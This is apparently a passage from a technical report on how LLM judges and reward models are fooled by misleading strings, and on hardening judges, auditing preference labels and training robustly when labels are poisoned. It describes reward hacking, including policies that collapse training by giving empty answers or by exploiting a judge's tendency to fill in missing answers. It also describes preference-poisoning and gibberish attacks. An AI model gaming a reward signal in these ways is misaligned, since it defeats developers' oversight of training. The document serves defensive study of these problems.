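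The near-zero rates apply to the kind of phrase Zhao and colleagues had in mind. Li and colleagues later tested Master-RM on a much larger set of strings. At least one string got a wrong response accepted on 9.6% of MATH questions and 8.9% of GSM8K questions, compared with 10.8% and 9.2% for Qwen2.5-RLVR. The 20,000 extra examples made almost no difference against these strings.

### Why variety can matter more than volume

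Li and colleagues fine-tuned three judges to resist the misleading strings they had found. They made 10,000 training examples for each judge from about 1,320 questions. Half of the examples were correct answers with casual lead-ins, to resemble what a model in training writes. The other half was split equally among misleading strings alone, plausible wrong answers, and misleading strings inside a plausible solution. The fine-tuning used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. Finding the strings took 30 to 40 minutes on one data-centre GPU for each combination of model and question set.

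The training strings came from models in the judge's own family, and the test strings came from other families. A question counted as a failure if any test string led the judge to accept a wrong response.

| Judge | No hardening | Strings drawn at random | Equal share for each mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-Judge | 30.4% | 32.3% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2.5-RLVR | 1.5% | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3-30B | 98.3% | 0.4% | 0.6% |

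Random drawing worked for the two Qwen judges but not for Omni-Judge, which is built on Llama. Omni-Judge learned to reject every string in its training pool but did slightly worse than before on strings from other families. On general-knowledge questions, its failure rate rose from 34% to 72%, and nearly all of those failures came from strings that imitate a heading in the judge's form. Only two of the 265 training strings imitated such a heading.

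The researchers sorted the 265 strings into nine kinds according to how they seemed to work, such as short ordinary text, chat markers and imitated headings. Two kinds made up 230 of the strings. When each kind got an equal share of the training examples, the failure rate fell to 10.0%. Judges failed on 97% of questions when the strings were grouped automatically by which questions they affected, and on nearly 100% when they were grouped by similarity of text, so the variety that helped was evidently in how the strings worked.

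Li and colleagues then tried smaller sets of strings on Omni-Judge:

| Strings used in training | Failures on strings from other families |
|---|---|
| 5, from five kinds | 1.3% |
| 10, covering all nine kinds | 4.0% |
| 20, spread across kinds | 12.5% |
| 50, spread across kinds | 99.9% |
| The 10 that worked on the most questions | 98.2% |
| The 10 phrases from the Master-RM study | 15.0% |

Training the judge on ten varied strings gave a rate of 3.99%, while training it on the ten strongest gave 98.17%. A developer who collected only the most effective attacks would have made this judge far worse than leaving it alone. Training on five strings appears to work even better, but that judge also rejected about one in six correct answers. The other judges accepted all the correct answers in the test, but those answers had the same format as the ones in training.

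The result for 50 strings is harder to explain. Li and colleagues attribute it to the mix of strings, because 41 of them came from just two kinds. But the full pool of 265 was about as lopsided, and drawing from it at random gave 32.3%. Each row comes from one training run, and a single string that the judge newly accepts can push the rate from near zero to near 100%, so some of these differences could be due to chance. On Qwen2.5-RLVR, the same experiment gave rates between 0.5% and 1.0% whether the researchers used 5 strings or 50. Variety therefore mattered a great deal for one judge, but there is no sign that it mattered for the others.

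### Newly discovered phrases

A hardened judge may only have memorised the kinds of string its developer knew about. To check this, Li and colleagues reran their search with a different random seed, found 3,954 strings that hadn't appeared the first time, and tried them on the hardened judges.

| Hardened judge | First test | New strings |
|---|---|---|
| Omni-Judge, random draw | 32.3% | 31.0% |
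| Omni-Judge, equal shares | 10.0% | 12.3% |
| Qwen2.5-RLVR, random draw | 0.5% | 8.8% |
| Qwen3-30B, random draw | 0.4% | 10.3% |

The advantage of equal shares persisted on Omni-Judge. This test used the same two trained judges as before, so it can't show whether retraining them would produce the same gap.

The Qwen judges failed on less than 1% of questions with the first set of strings and about 10% with the new one. Part of that rise may be because the new set is about nine times as large, which gives a judge many more chances to fail on each question. Even so, a low failure rate on one set doesn't predict the rate on another. The rate also varied by subject, with Qwen3-30B failing on 19% of GSM8K questions but only 1% of general-knowledge questions.

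Li and colleagues also searched for strings that the hardened judges were likely to write. None of 807 attempts worked on Qwen3-30B, and 18 of 685 worked on Qwen2.5-RLVR, mostly by imitating a heading. None of 50 worked on Omni-Judge, but this is weak evidence. Omni-Judge tends to write plausible answers in that position, and the same kind of search had found few usable strings even before hardening.

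Hardening can teach a judge to react to the misleading strings instead of checking the answer. The researchers gave the hardened Omni-Judge wrong answers without these strings, and it accepted only 9 of 11,400 on MATH, so it hadn't learned to treat the absence of a string as a sign of a correct answer. The opposite mistake also needs a test. Because the strings appeared only in training examples labelled wrong, the judge might reject a correct answer that contains one.

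### What happened when a policy trained against the judge

Fixed lists of strings can't show what a policy will learn to write during training, so Li and colleagues also trained policies with the judges' verdicts as the reward. They used GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method in which the policy writes several answers to each problem and learns from how each scores relative to the group. The policy was a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters. Each run produced 8,000 answers to 500 problems, and the researchers did ten runs with the ordinary Qwen3-30B judge and ten with a hardened one, first on MATH and then on GSM8K.

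They said a run had collapsed if the judge accepted at least 200 wrong answers.

| Result | MATH, ordinary judge | MATH, hardened judge | GSM8K, ordinary judge | GSM8K, hardened judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed runs | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Wrong answers accepted, median run | 168 | 40 | 86 | 17 |
| Wrong answers accepted, average | 655 | 42 | 665 | 27 |
| Accepted answers that were right | 52.5% | 87.9% | 78.6% | 96.7% |
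| All answers that were right | 15.4% | 19.0% | 6.2% | 12.8% |

If the judges were equally good, a split as uneven as 5 to 0 would occur about 3% of the time, and one as uneven as 3 to 0 about 21% of the time. The counts of wrong answers are stronger evidence because they were consistently lower with the hardened judge on both sets. In two of the ten MATH runs with the hardened judge, training still failed, and the policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 words on average.

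Most of the damage came from a simple exploit, giving empty answers. Of the 13,190 wrong answers the ordinary judge accepted across its 20 runs, 11,594 were empty. Rejecting empty answers takes one line of code and no retraining, although the policy might then have found another exploit. Excluding empty answers, the ordinary judge accepted about 80 wrong answers per run and the hardened judge about 31, so hardening also helped against other wrong answers.

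These runs don't test the effect of variety, because the hardened judge was trained on randomly drawn strings, which was enough for Qwen3-30B. Li and colleagues tried to compare both kinds of training on Omni-Judge, but the small policy never found the strings that fool Omni-Judge, and even the unhardened judge didn't collapse.

The main comparison also uses a very small policy. With a 7-billion-parameter policy, the ordinary judge accepted 96, 164 and 191 wrong answers in three runs. That is fewer than the smaller policy's average, but the larger policy still regularly received false rewards. The researchers don't report matching runs with the hardened judge, so its benefit for a larger policy is unmeasured.

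The results for General-Verifier are the clearest warning against relying on fixed tests. It had resisted the discovered strings better than any other judge, with failure rates below 4% on every question set. When Li and colleagues used it as the reward, all five runs collapsed, and in each run the judge accepted wrong answers in about half of the policy's 8,000 responses. The policy had learned to exploit the judge's tendency to fill in missing answers. A developer who relabels the policy's own responses in several rounds should therefore read a sample of the winners after each round rather than rely only on a test from before training.

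### Hardening a judge that compares answers

Neither study on hardening judges trained a judge to choose between two responses, and Li and colleagues' reinforcement-learning runs covered only mathematics. The method could also work for preference data, but it would need different training examples.

Learning that an empty phrase always means a wrong answer does little harm to a correctness judge, but a preference judge that learned to penalize headings or a cheerful tone would start rejecting good answers that have them. Those errors would also be one-sided, which is the most harmful kind in training. To avoid this, a developer can take pairs in which people have already identified the better answer and apply each edit to the better answer in some pairs, the worse answer in others, and both in the rest. The label stays with the better answer, so the style no longer predicts which answer wins.

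The developer should also reserve some kinds of edit for testing. For instance, if the judge trains on longer answers and added emoji, the test can use changes of tone and layout. The test should count label flips and measure agreement with people on unedited pairs, since a judge can become harder to sway by becoming less sensitive to quality.

A high rank on a benchmark can't replace that test, even for a reward model trained on preference pairs. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026), Zhang, Huo and colleagues attacked the model ranked first on RewardBench 2, a public benchmark for reward models. They trained a language model to write text that the reward model would score highly, and it produced unreadable text. The reward model gave GPT-5's answers an average of 17.5 and the gibberish an average of 33.6 or 43.8, depending on the version of the attack. Randomly chosen tokens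 averaged −3.4, so the reward model didn't score all nonsense highly. A perplexity filter would probably catch text this strange, so it is a different problem from benign wording.

Zhang and colleagues also describe an earlier method, Adv-RM, that searches for readable responses that one reward model scores highly and others don't. These responses could serve as examples for hardening a judge, without anyone having to guess which styles to test. But the method would miss a bias that all the models share, such as a preference for longer answers.

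## Auditing labels and training on data that may be corrupted

Even a hardened judge will get some pairs wrong, so a developer also needs to check its labels. Errors caused by wording are concentrated in the pairs that contain it and barely change the average for the whole dataset. An audit therefore has to compare labels across sources, which requires a record of where each response came from.

### What to record for each pair

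| Record | What an auditor can do with it |
|---|---|
| Model, version and organisation behind each response, with the date | Compare suppliers, and tell a planted phrase from one the policy found |
| Dataset that supplied the prompt | Trace a problem to a contributed source |
| Exact version of the judge | Notice when a provider's update changes the verdicts |
| Full text of the rubric | Compare verdicts before and after an edit |
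| Raw verdict, including all scores and both orders | Tell a 9 to 4 win from a 9 to 7 win, and try other thresholds |
| Discarded pairs, with the reason | Check whether the discards removed mostly one supplier's losses |

Developers should save these while labelling, because some are hard to recover later. For example, a provider may withdraw the version of a closed judge that assigned the labels.

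### How many pairs people have to read

The basic audit asks people to choose the better response without seeing the judge's verdict, then counts how often they disagree with it. Some disagreement is normal. To tell a disagreement rate of $p_1$ from one of $p_2$, an auditor needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

pairs in each group. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference that really exists.

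Suppose people normally disagree with the judge on 30% of pairs. In the 60,000-pair example, the supplier's wording flipped 1,200 labels, which raises disagreement across the dataset by at most 2 percentage points. Those labels are a fifth of the supplier's 6,000 pairs, so disagreement there could reach 50%. The table uses 45% because some flips will fall on pairs where people already disagreed with the judge.

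| Comparison | Disagreement | Pairs in each group |
|---|---|---|
| Whole dataset against one known to be sound | 32% against 30% | 8,400 |
| One supplier's pairs against other suppliers' | 45% against 30% | 160 |

People would have to read 16,800 pairs to find the problem in the overall average, but only 320 to find it in the supplier's pairs. They can't check the supplier's pairs separately without a record of who supplied each response.

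Checking many suppliers takes larger samples. With 30 suppliers and a 5% significance level, one or two honest ones would look suspicious by chance. Dividing the significance level by 30 prevents most of these false alarms but roughly doubles the sample needed, to about 320 pairs per group.

The direction of a judge's disagreements with people is better evidence of whether wording swayed the judge than the disagreement rate is. A supplier's rate may be high only because it answered harder prompts. If people disagree with the judge on 72 of a supplier's 160 pairs, an unbiased judge should have favoured the supplier in about 36 of them. A split of 48 to 24 in the supplier's favour would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. This check doesn't need a comparison group.

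### Planted pairs, second judges and caps

A developer can audit a judge with planted pairs, for which people have already agreed on a winner. The developer mixes these in with the real pairs the judge labels. Half of the planted pairs can be ordinary, and the other half can have the suspect wording added to the losing response. If the judge mislabels 5% of the ordinary pairs and 15% of the altered ones, about 140 pairs of each kind are usually enough to detect the difference.

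Planted pairs can also reveal a change in the judge that a test beforehand would miss, because the developer can spread them throughout a labelling run. They test only the styles the developer thought to include, though. People outside the team shouldn't know which pairs are planted, and the developer must remove these pairs or restore their correct labels before training.

Re-judging means having a second model label a sample of the pairs again. It works best against wording tuned to the first judge, since answers that BITE tuned on one judge seldom worked on another, although the tuned preambles of Alazraki and colleagues did transfer to a second judge. It is weaker against biases that judges share, such as a preference for length. The second judge should have a differently worded rubric, because judges that share a bad rubric tend to share its errors. The auditor should also break down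 the judges' disagreements by supplier, and have people read some of the pairs on which the judges agree.

Capping a supplier's share of the dataset reduces the number of wrong labels it can cause, but doesn't lower its win rate in the remaining pairs, so a reward model could still learn to favour its style. The cap should apply to a whole family of related models, because a supplier could otherwise get around it by releasing several.

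Pairing a supplier's responses with each other may protect the labels better than a cap. If both responses have the same style, the style can't predict which one wins. The developer could still learn which of the supplier's responses are better, but couldn't compare them with those of other models.

### Deriving a loss for a known flip rate

Some training methods try to reduce the harm from wrong labels without finding them. *PORT* (2026) sorts robust versions of DPO by whether they soften the labels, filter out pairs or give pairs different weights. The simplest correction to derive is robust DPO, or rDPO, from *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024). It assumes that every label has the same known probability $\varepsilon < 1/2$ of being flipped.

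Let $L$ be the DPO loss for the correct order of a pair and $L'$ the loss for the reverse order. The developer sees only the recorded order, so the new loss has to combine the loss for that order, with weight $a$, and the loss for its reverse, with weight $b$. If the recorded order is correct, the combination equals $aL + bL'$. If it is flipped, the combination equals $aL' + bL$. The average is

$$\big[(1-\varepsilon)a + \varepsilon b\big]L + \big[(1-\varepsilon)b + \varepsilon a\big]L'$$

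For this to equal $L$, the first bracket must be 1 and the second 0. Solving the two equations gives

$$a = \frac{1-\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}, \qquad b = -\frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

With a flip rate of 10%, $a$ is 1.125 and $b$ is −0.125. An earlier method, conservative DPO (cDPO), adds the two losses with weights $1-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$ instead of subtracting one from the other. This makes the model less confident, but the average no longer equals the clean loss.

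The next table shows how strongly each loss pushes the model, before multiplying by $\beta$, when 10% of labels are flipped. The values are for the point in training when $S$, the expression inside $\sigma$ for the correct order, is 1.

| Loss | Push from a correct label | Push from a flipped label, in the wrong direction | Average push in the right direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, no flips | 0.269 | – | 0.269 |
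| DPO | 0.269 | 0.731 | 0.169 |
| cDPO | 0.169 | 0.631 | 0.089 |
| rDPO | 0.394 | 0.856 | 0.269 |

On average, rDPO makes the same updates that DPO would make on clean labels. But its update on each pair is larger than DPO's, even when the label is flipped, so it needs more data for the correct labels to cancel the effect of the flipped ones. Chowdhury and colleagues estimate that at a flip rate of $\varepsilon$, rDPO needs about $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many pairs as DPO needs with clean labels. That is 1.6 times as many at a flip rate of 10% and 25 times at 40%. Their proof covers log-linear policies, in which the log-probabilities depend linearly on fixed features of the text, apart from a normalising term.

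One experiment trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews, using 10,000 pairs with 40% of the labels flipped at random. After 1,000 steps, the average reward was 0.88 with DPO, 0.83 with cDPO and 0.99 with rDPO, which matched DPO trained on clean labels. On the Helpful and Harmless data, rDPO improved Llama 2 7B's win rate by 51%, compared with 46% for DPO and 39% for cDPO.

### Why one flip rate doesn't fit errors caused by wording

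Suppose a certain kind of response wins a share $p$ of its recorded comparisons. A model trained with rDPO will estimate that it deserved to win

$$q = \frac{p-\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad q - \tfrac12 = \frac{p - \tfrac12}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

The second equation shows that the correction always moves a win rate further from 50%. This is the right adjustment for random flips, which pull win rates towards 50%. With 2% of labels flipped, it restores a recorded 78.8% to the true 80%.

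In the running example, the supplier should win 50% of its comparisons, but label flips in its favour raise its win rate to 70%. Applying rDPO with the dataset's overall flip rate of 2% raises the estimate to 70.8%, and using the share of wrong labels among the supplier's own pairs, 20%, raises it to 83%. No single flip rate can bring the estimate back to 50%, because rDPO assumes that the supplier's wins and losses are equally likely to be wrong.

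The correction has to treat the supplier's wins and losses differently. If the wording flips a share $f$ of the supplier's losses and none of its wins, an observed win rate of $p$ means the deserved win rate is $(p-f)/(1-f)$. For example, if $p$ is 70% and $f$ is 40%, the deserved win rate is 50%. The developer could estimate $f$ from planted pairs, but would need a separate estimate for each supplier and probably for each kind of prompt.

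*Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) concentrates on uncertain preferences because it assumes that prompts and responses typically come from a well-understood, controllable process. That assumption fails with an outside supplier, where the attacker writes the responses. The method also requires a noisy preference probability for each pair. A judge's raw verdicts could provide one, but a judge swayed by a phrase may be as confident as one that is right.

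### Training against a known bias

*One Goal, Many Challenges* (Afzali, Afsharrad and colleagues, 2025) studied errors that depend on content. Its method, CNRPO, needs a small example dataset for each bias, such as pairs in which the longer response usually wins. Users don't need to know what share of the main dataset the bias affects.

Training has two stages. In the first, the developer adds a trigger to the prompts in the example dataset and trains the model on them with DPO, so that it learns to show the bias when the trigger is present. In the second, the model trains on the main dataset without the trigger, using the loss

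$$-\log\sigma\big(\gamma\,h_\theta(x) - \beta\,h_{\mathrm{ref}}(x) + \alpha\,h_\theta(x+t)\big), \qquad h(x) = \log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi(y_l \mid x)}$$

where $t$ is the trigger, and $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are settings that the developer chooses. Training treats the last term as a constant. If the bias alone would favour the chosen response, that term is large and positive, the loss is already small, and the pair teaches the model little. A pair whose winner goes against the bias gets more weight.

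The researchers trained Llama 2 7B on UltraFeedback with added length bias. They used GPT-4 to compare the model's answers to 150 prompts before and after preference training. The figures below are for a bias affecting 30% of the data.

| Method | Win rate | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 36% | 407 |
| cDPO | 34% | 366 |
| rDPO | 57% | 450 |
| CNRPO | 49% | 363 |

rDPO produced the longest answers, as the derivation would suggest when the errors favour length. It also had the highest win rate, but GPT-4 may itself reward length, so that result is hard to interpret. The pattern was the same with a bias affecting 50% of the data. In a separate test, with harmful preferences making up 5% to 15% of the data, CNRPO had the lowest harmfulness score at every level.

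The length experiment doesn't quite reproduce wrong labels, because Afzali and colleagues describe choosing pairs in which the winner was already much longer, and some of those winners may have deserved to win. Their rates of 30% and 50% are also far above the 2% in the running example. Still, CNRPO fits the problem of wording better than rDPO does, because planted pairs could provide the example dataset. A developer would have to name the style first, and should check afterwards that the trigger no longer works.

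### Training when an attacker chooses the flips

*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) assumes that an attacker can flip any $K$ labels. The developer knows an upper limit on $K$ but not which labels were flipped. The policy is log-linear, as in the rDPO proof.

For such a policy, flipping a pair's label changes its contribution to the training gradient by a fixed amount. The size of that change, $s_i$, is $\beta$ times the distance between the two responses' features, regardless of which response won. The developer can therefore compute $s_i$ for every pair before training. Trim-K removes the $K$ pairs with the largest $s_i$, and Soft-Trim-K keeps them with smaller weights.

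The guarantee covers every possible set of up to $K$ flips. Let $T$ be the sum of the $K$ largest impacts, $\delta$ the next largest, and $N$ the number of pairs. The gradient after the attack and the trimming then differs from the clean one by at most

$$\frac{K\delta + T}{N} + \frac{K\delta}{N-K}$$

The first part is the effect of discarding good pairs, and the second is the effect of flipped labels that remain after trimming. The corresponding limit for ordinary DPO is $T/N$, which is never larger than the limit for trimming, so this formula doesn't prove that trimming helps. A tighter version uses the actual effect of the discarded pairs. Yang, Xu and Lai say their theorem doesn't rank the methods.

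The experiments are therefore the main evidence. The researchers used 160,000 pairs of Reddit answers and flipped 30% of the labels. They measured how far each policy was from one trained on the clean labels, with 0 meaning no difference.

| Attack | Baseline | Trim-K | Soft-Trim-K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flips the pairs with the largest potential impact | 0.155 | 0.018 | 0.064 |
| Flips pairs to steer the policy to a chosen target | 0.130 | 0.118 | 0.123 |

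In the second row, all three methods add a penalty for moving away from the starting parameters. The first attack is close to a best case for Trim-K because it flips the same pairs that Trim-K removes. Against the targeted attack, trimming reduced the distance by 9%. On this dataset and two others, the versions with the penalty beat DPO when 20% to 30% of the labels were flipped. With fewer flips, trimming and the penalty could do more harm than good.

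That is discouraging for judge manipulation, where perhaps 2% of labels are wrong. Wording also tends to flip pairs whose responses are nearly tied, and Trim-K will keep those pairs if the responses have similar features. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* adds that beyond log-linear policies, a flip's effect generally depends on the model's current parameters, so the developer of a large language model can't compute a fixed ranking before training. The researchers have tested their approach only on small log-linear policies.

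### Finding and reversing wrong labels

Two other methods estimate which labels are wrong and reverse them. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) bases its estimate on the preferences of the policy being trained. If the policy has come to favour the chosen response more strongly than it does in most pairs, the method treats the label as correct. If the policy clearly favours the rejected response, the method trains on the reverse order. If the two responses are nearly tied, the method discourages a strong preference either way. Each pair gets a mixture of these three treatments. Training starts with ordinary DPO because the policy's early preferences are unreliable.

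A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with PLC-DPO on data with 30% of labels flipped at random won 62% of comparisons with a model trained with DPO on unflipped labels. However, the test had only 80 questions, and a reward model chose the winners. In a run with 20% of labels corrupted, a flipped pair received a higher "flip" weight than an unflipped one about 73% of the time. That is better than guessing but too unreliable for auditing, and Cho and colleagues warn against treating the weights as an audit of the dataset.

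PerpCorrect, from Kong, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Perplexity-aware Correction for Robust Alignment with Noisy Preferences*, uses perplexity to find wrong labels. A perplexity filter looks for strange text in one response, whereas PerpCorrect compares the two responses in a pair:

$$\mathrm{PPLDiff} = \log \mathrm{PPL}(\text{chosen}) - \log \mathrm{PPL}(\text{rejected})$$

The developer first trains a helper model on about 50 pairs with trusted labels. Good responses should then be more predictable to it than bad ones. PPLDiff measures how much less predictable the response labeled better is than the one labeled worse, so a high value suggests a flipped label. The method fits two bell curves to these values, one for correct labels and one for flipped labels. It takes the pairs at the two extremes, reverses the labels that look flipped, and trains the helper on both groups too. After several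 rounds, it reverses the label of every pair whose PPLDiff is above the point where the curves cross.

Kong and colleagues tested PerpCorrect on random flips. The table gives accuracy at ranking held-out pairs.

| Dataset and model | Labels flipped | DPO | rDPO | PerpCorrect, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golden HH, Llama 2 7B | 10% | 92.5% | 96.7% | 97.5% |
| Golden HH, Llama 2 7B | 40% | 53.2% | 90.5% | 94.9% |
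| OASST1, Phi-2 | 10% | 66.9% | 64.0% | 71.3% |
| OASST1, Phi-2 | 40% | 52.4% | 45.2% | 68.5% |

PerpCorrect did best in all four rows. On the harder OASST1 data, rDPO did worse than DPO, so a correction that is right on average can still fail in practice. The number of trusted pairs mattered a lot. With 40% of the Golden HH labels flipped, accuracy was 81% with ten trusted pairs, 95% with 50 and 96% with 200. The drawback is that the developer has to retrain the helper and score the whole dataset several times.

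PerpCorrect would probably miss flips that all favour one style. If none of the 50 trusted pairs contains that style, the helper gets no training signal about whether the style should win. Benign wording is usually predictable, so the wrongly chosen response has lower perplexity and its label looks correct. The most predictable of these responses could then enter the next round of training as reliable examples, which would train the helper to favour the style.

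At that point the method could make the labels worse. The supplier in the example has 4,200 recorded wins and 1,800 losses, and the losses are all correct. A helper that favours the supplier's style may mistake those losses for errors and reverse them. PLC-DPO has the same weakness, because its policy learns from the labels it is correcting. A developer could reduce the risk by including the style equally often among the winners and losers in the trusted pairs, then checking whether the method finds labels that were flipped on purpose.

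### Keeping fine-tuning data separate

Baumgärtner and colleagues' attack poisoned both the fine-tuning data and the reward model's training data. To defend against it without having to find wrong labels, they recommend taking the two datasets from different sources, or getting the reward model's data from a trusted source. A clean reward model seldom selects the attacker's text, and a poisoned one has little of that text to select if the policy hasn't learned to write it.

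Their results suggest how strongly poisoning must affect each stage for an attack to succeed. Every attack succeeded when the fine-tuned model mentioned the attacker's subject in more than 5.3% of its samples. With one exception, in successful attacks the reward model also preferred the attacker's response to the originally chosen one at least 82.8% of the time. The researchers only approximated the defence, by having a clean reward model rank answers from policies trained in the poisoned process. They didn't retrain the policies on its choices, so the long-term benefit is uncertain.

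DPO has no separate reward model to protect. Each preference pair teaches the policy which response to prefer and also raises the probability of that response relative to the other, so one poisoned source can affect both. The developer can still keep the preference data separate from the supervised fine-tuning that comes before DPO. If none of the chosen responses in the preference data appear in the fine-tuning data, the policy starts DPO without having been trained to imitate the supplier's style.

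This should help somewhat, since a policy can learn to rank a style highly and still rarely write in it. But it isn't reliable, because DPO on poisoned pairs has also raised some behaviours from below 1% of answers to most answers. Baumgärtner and colleagues ran no DPO experiments.

When preference data comes from separate suppliers, the developer can train a small reward model on all but one supplier's pairs, then use it to predict the winners in the pairs left out. If the judge picked that supplier's responses in 70% of comparisons and the reward model picks them in 50%, people should read a sample of those pairs. The check would fail if the judge had also favored the same style in other suppliers' responses.

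### A checklist in order

"Untested" means no study cited here measured whether the step reduces or reveals wrong labels, although other researchers may have done so.

| Step | What to do | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Save the source of each response, the judge and rubric versions, the raw verdicts and the discarded pairs | Untested |
| 2 | Reword losing answers and count how many labels the planned judge flips | Tested against judge manipulation, mostly without human rulings on which answer was better |
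| 3 | Have people read the verdicts that a rubric change reverses, source by source | Untested; a second benchmark, the nearest tested check, missed the largest fall |
| 4 | Delete special tokens and reject empty responses | Deleting tokens: tested against judge manipulation, with no benefit for the one judge tried. Rejecting empty responses: untested |
| 5 | Show the judge plainly worded copies of the responses | Tested against judge manipulation; removed most of the gain from style edits |
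| 6 | Harden the judge on varied examples | Tested against judge manipulation, but only for judges that check correctness |
| 7 | Cap each model family's share, and pair some of its responses with each other | Untested |
| 8 | Plant pairs with known winners throughout the labelling run | Untested |
| 9 | Re-judge a sample with an unrelated model and a reworded rubric | Tested against judge manipulation only in part: style edits seldom fooled a second judge, but tuned preambles did |
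| 10 | Have people read about 160 pairs per supplier, or 320 if there are many suppliers, and count which side the judge's errors favour | Untested |
| 11 | If one supplier benefits, relabel or remove all its pairs, not just its doubtful wins or losses | Untested |
| 12 | Keep the preference data's responses out of the fine-tuning data | Tested only on other label noise: poisoned pairs that an attacker had added, in a simulation without DPO |
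| 13 | Use rDPO or PerpCorrect for scattered errors, and CNRPO for a bias that the developer can name | Tested only on other label noise |
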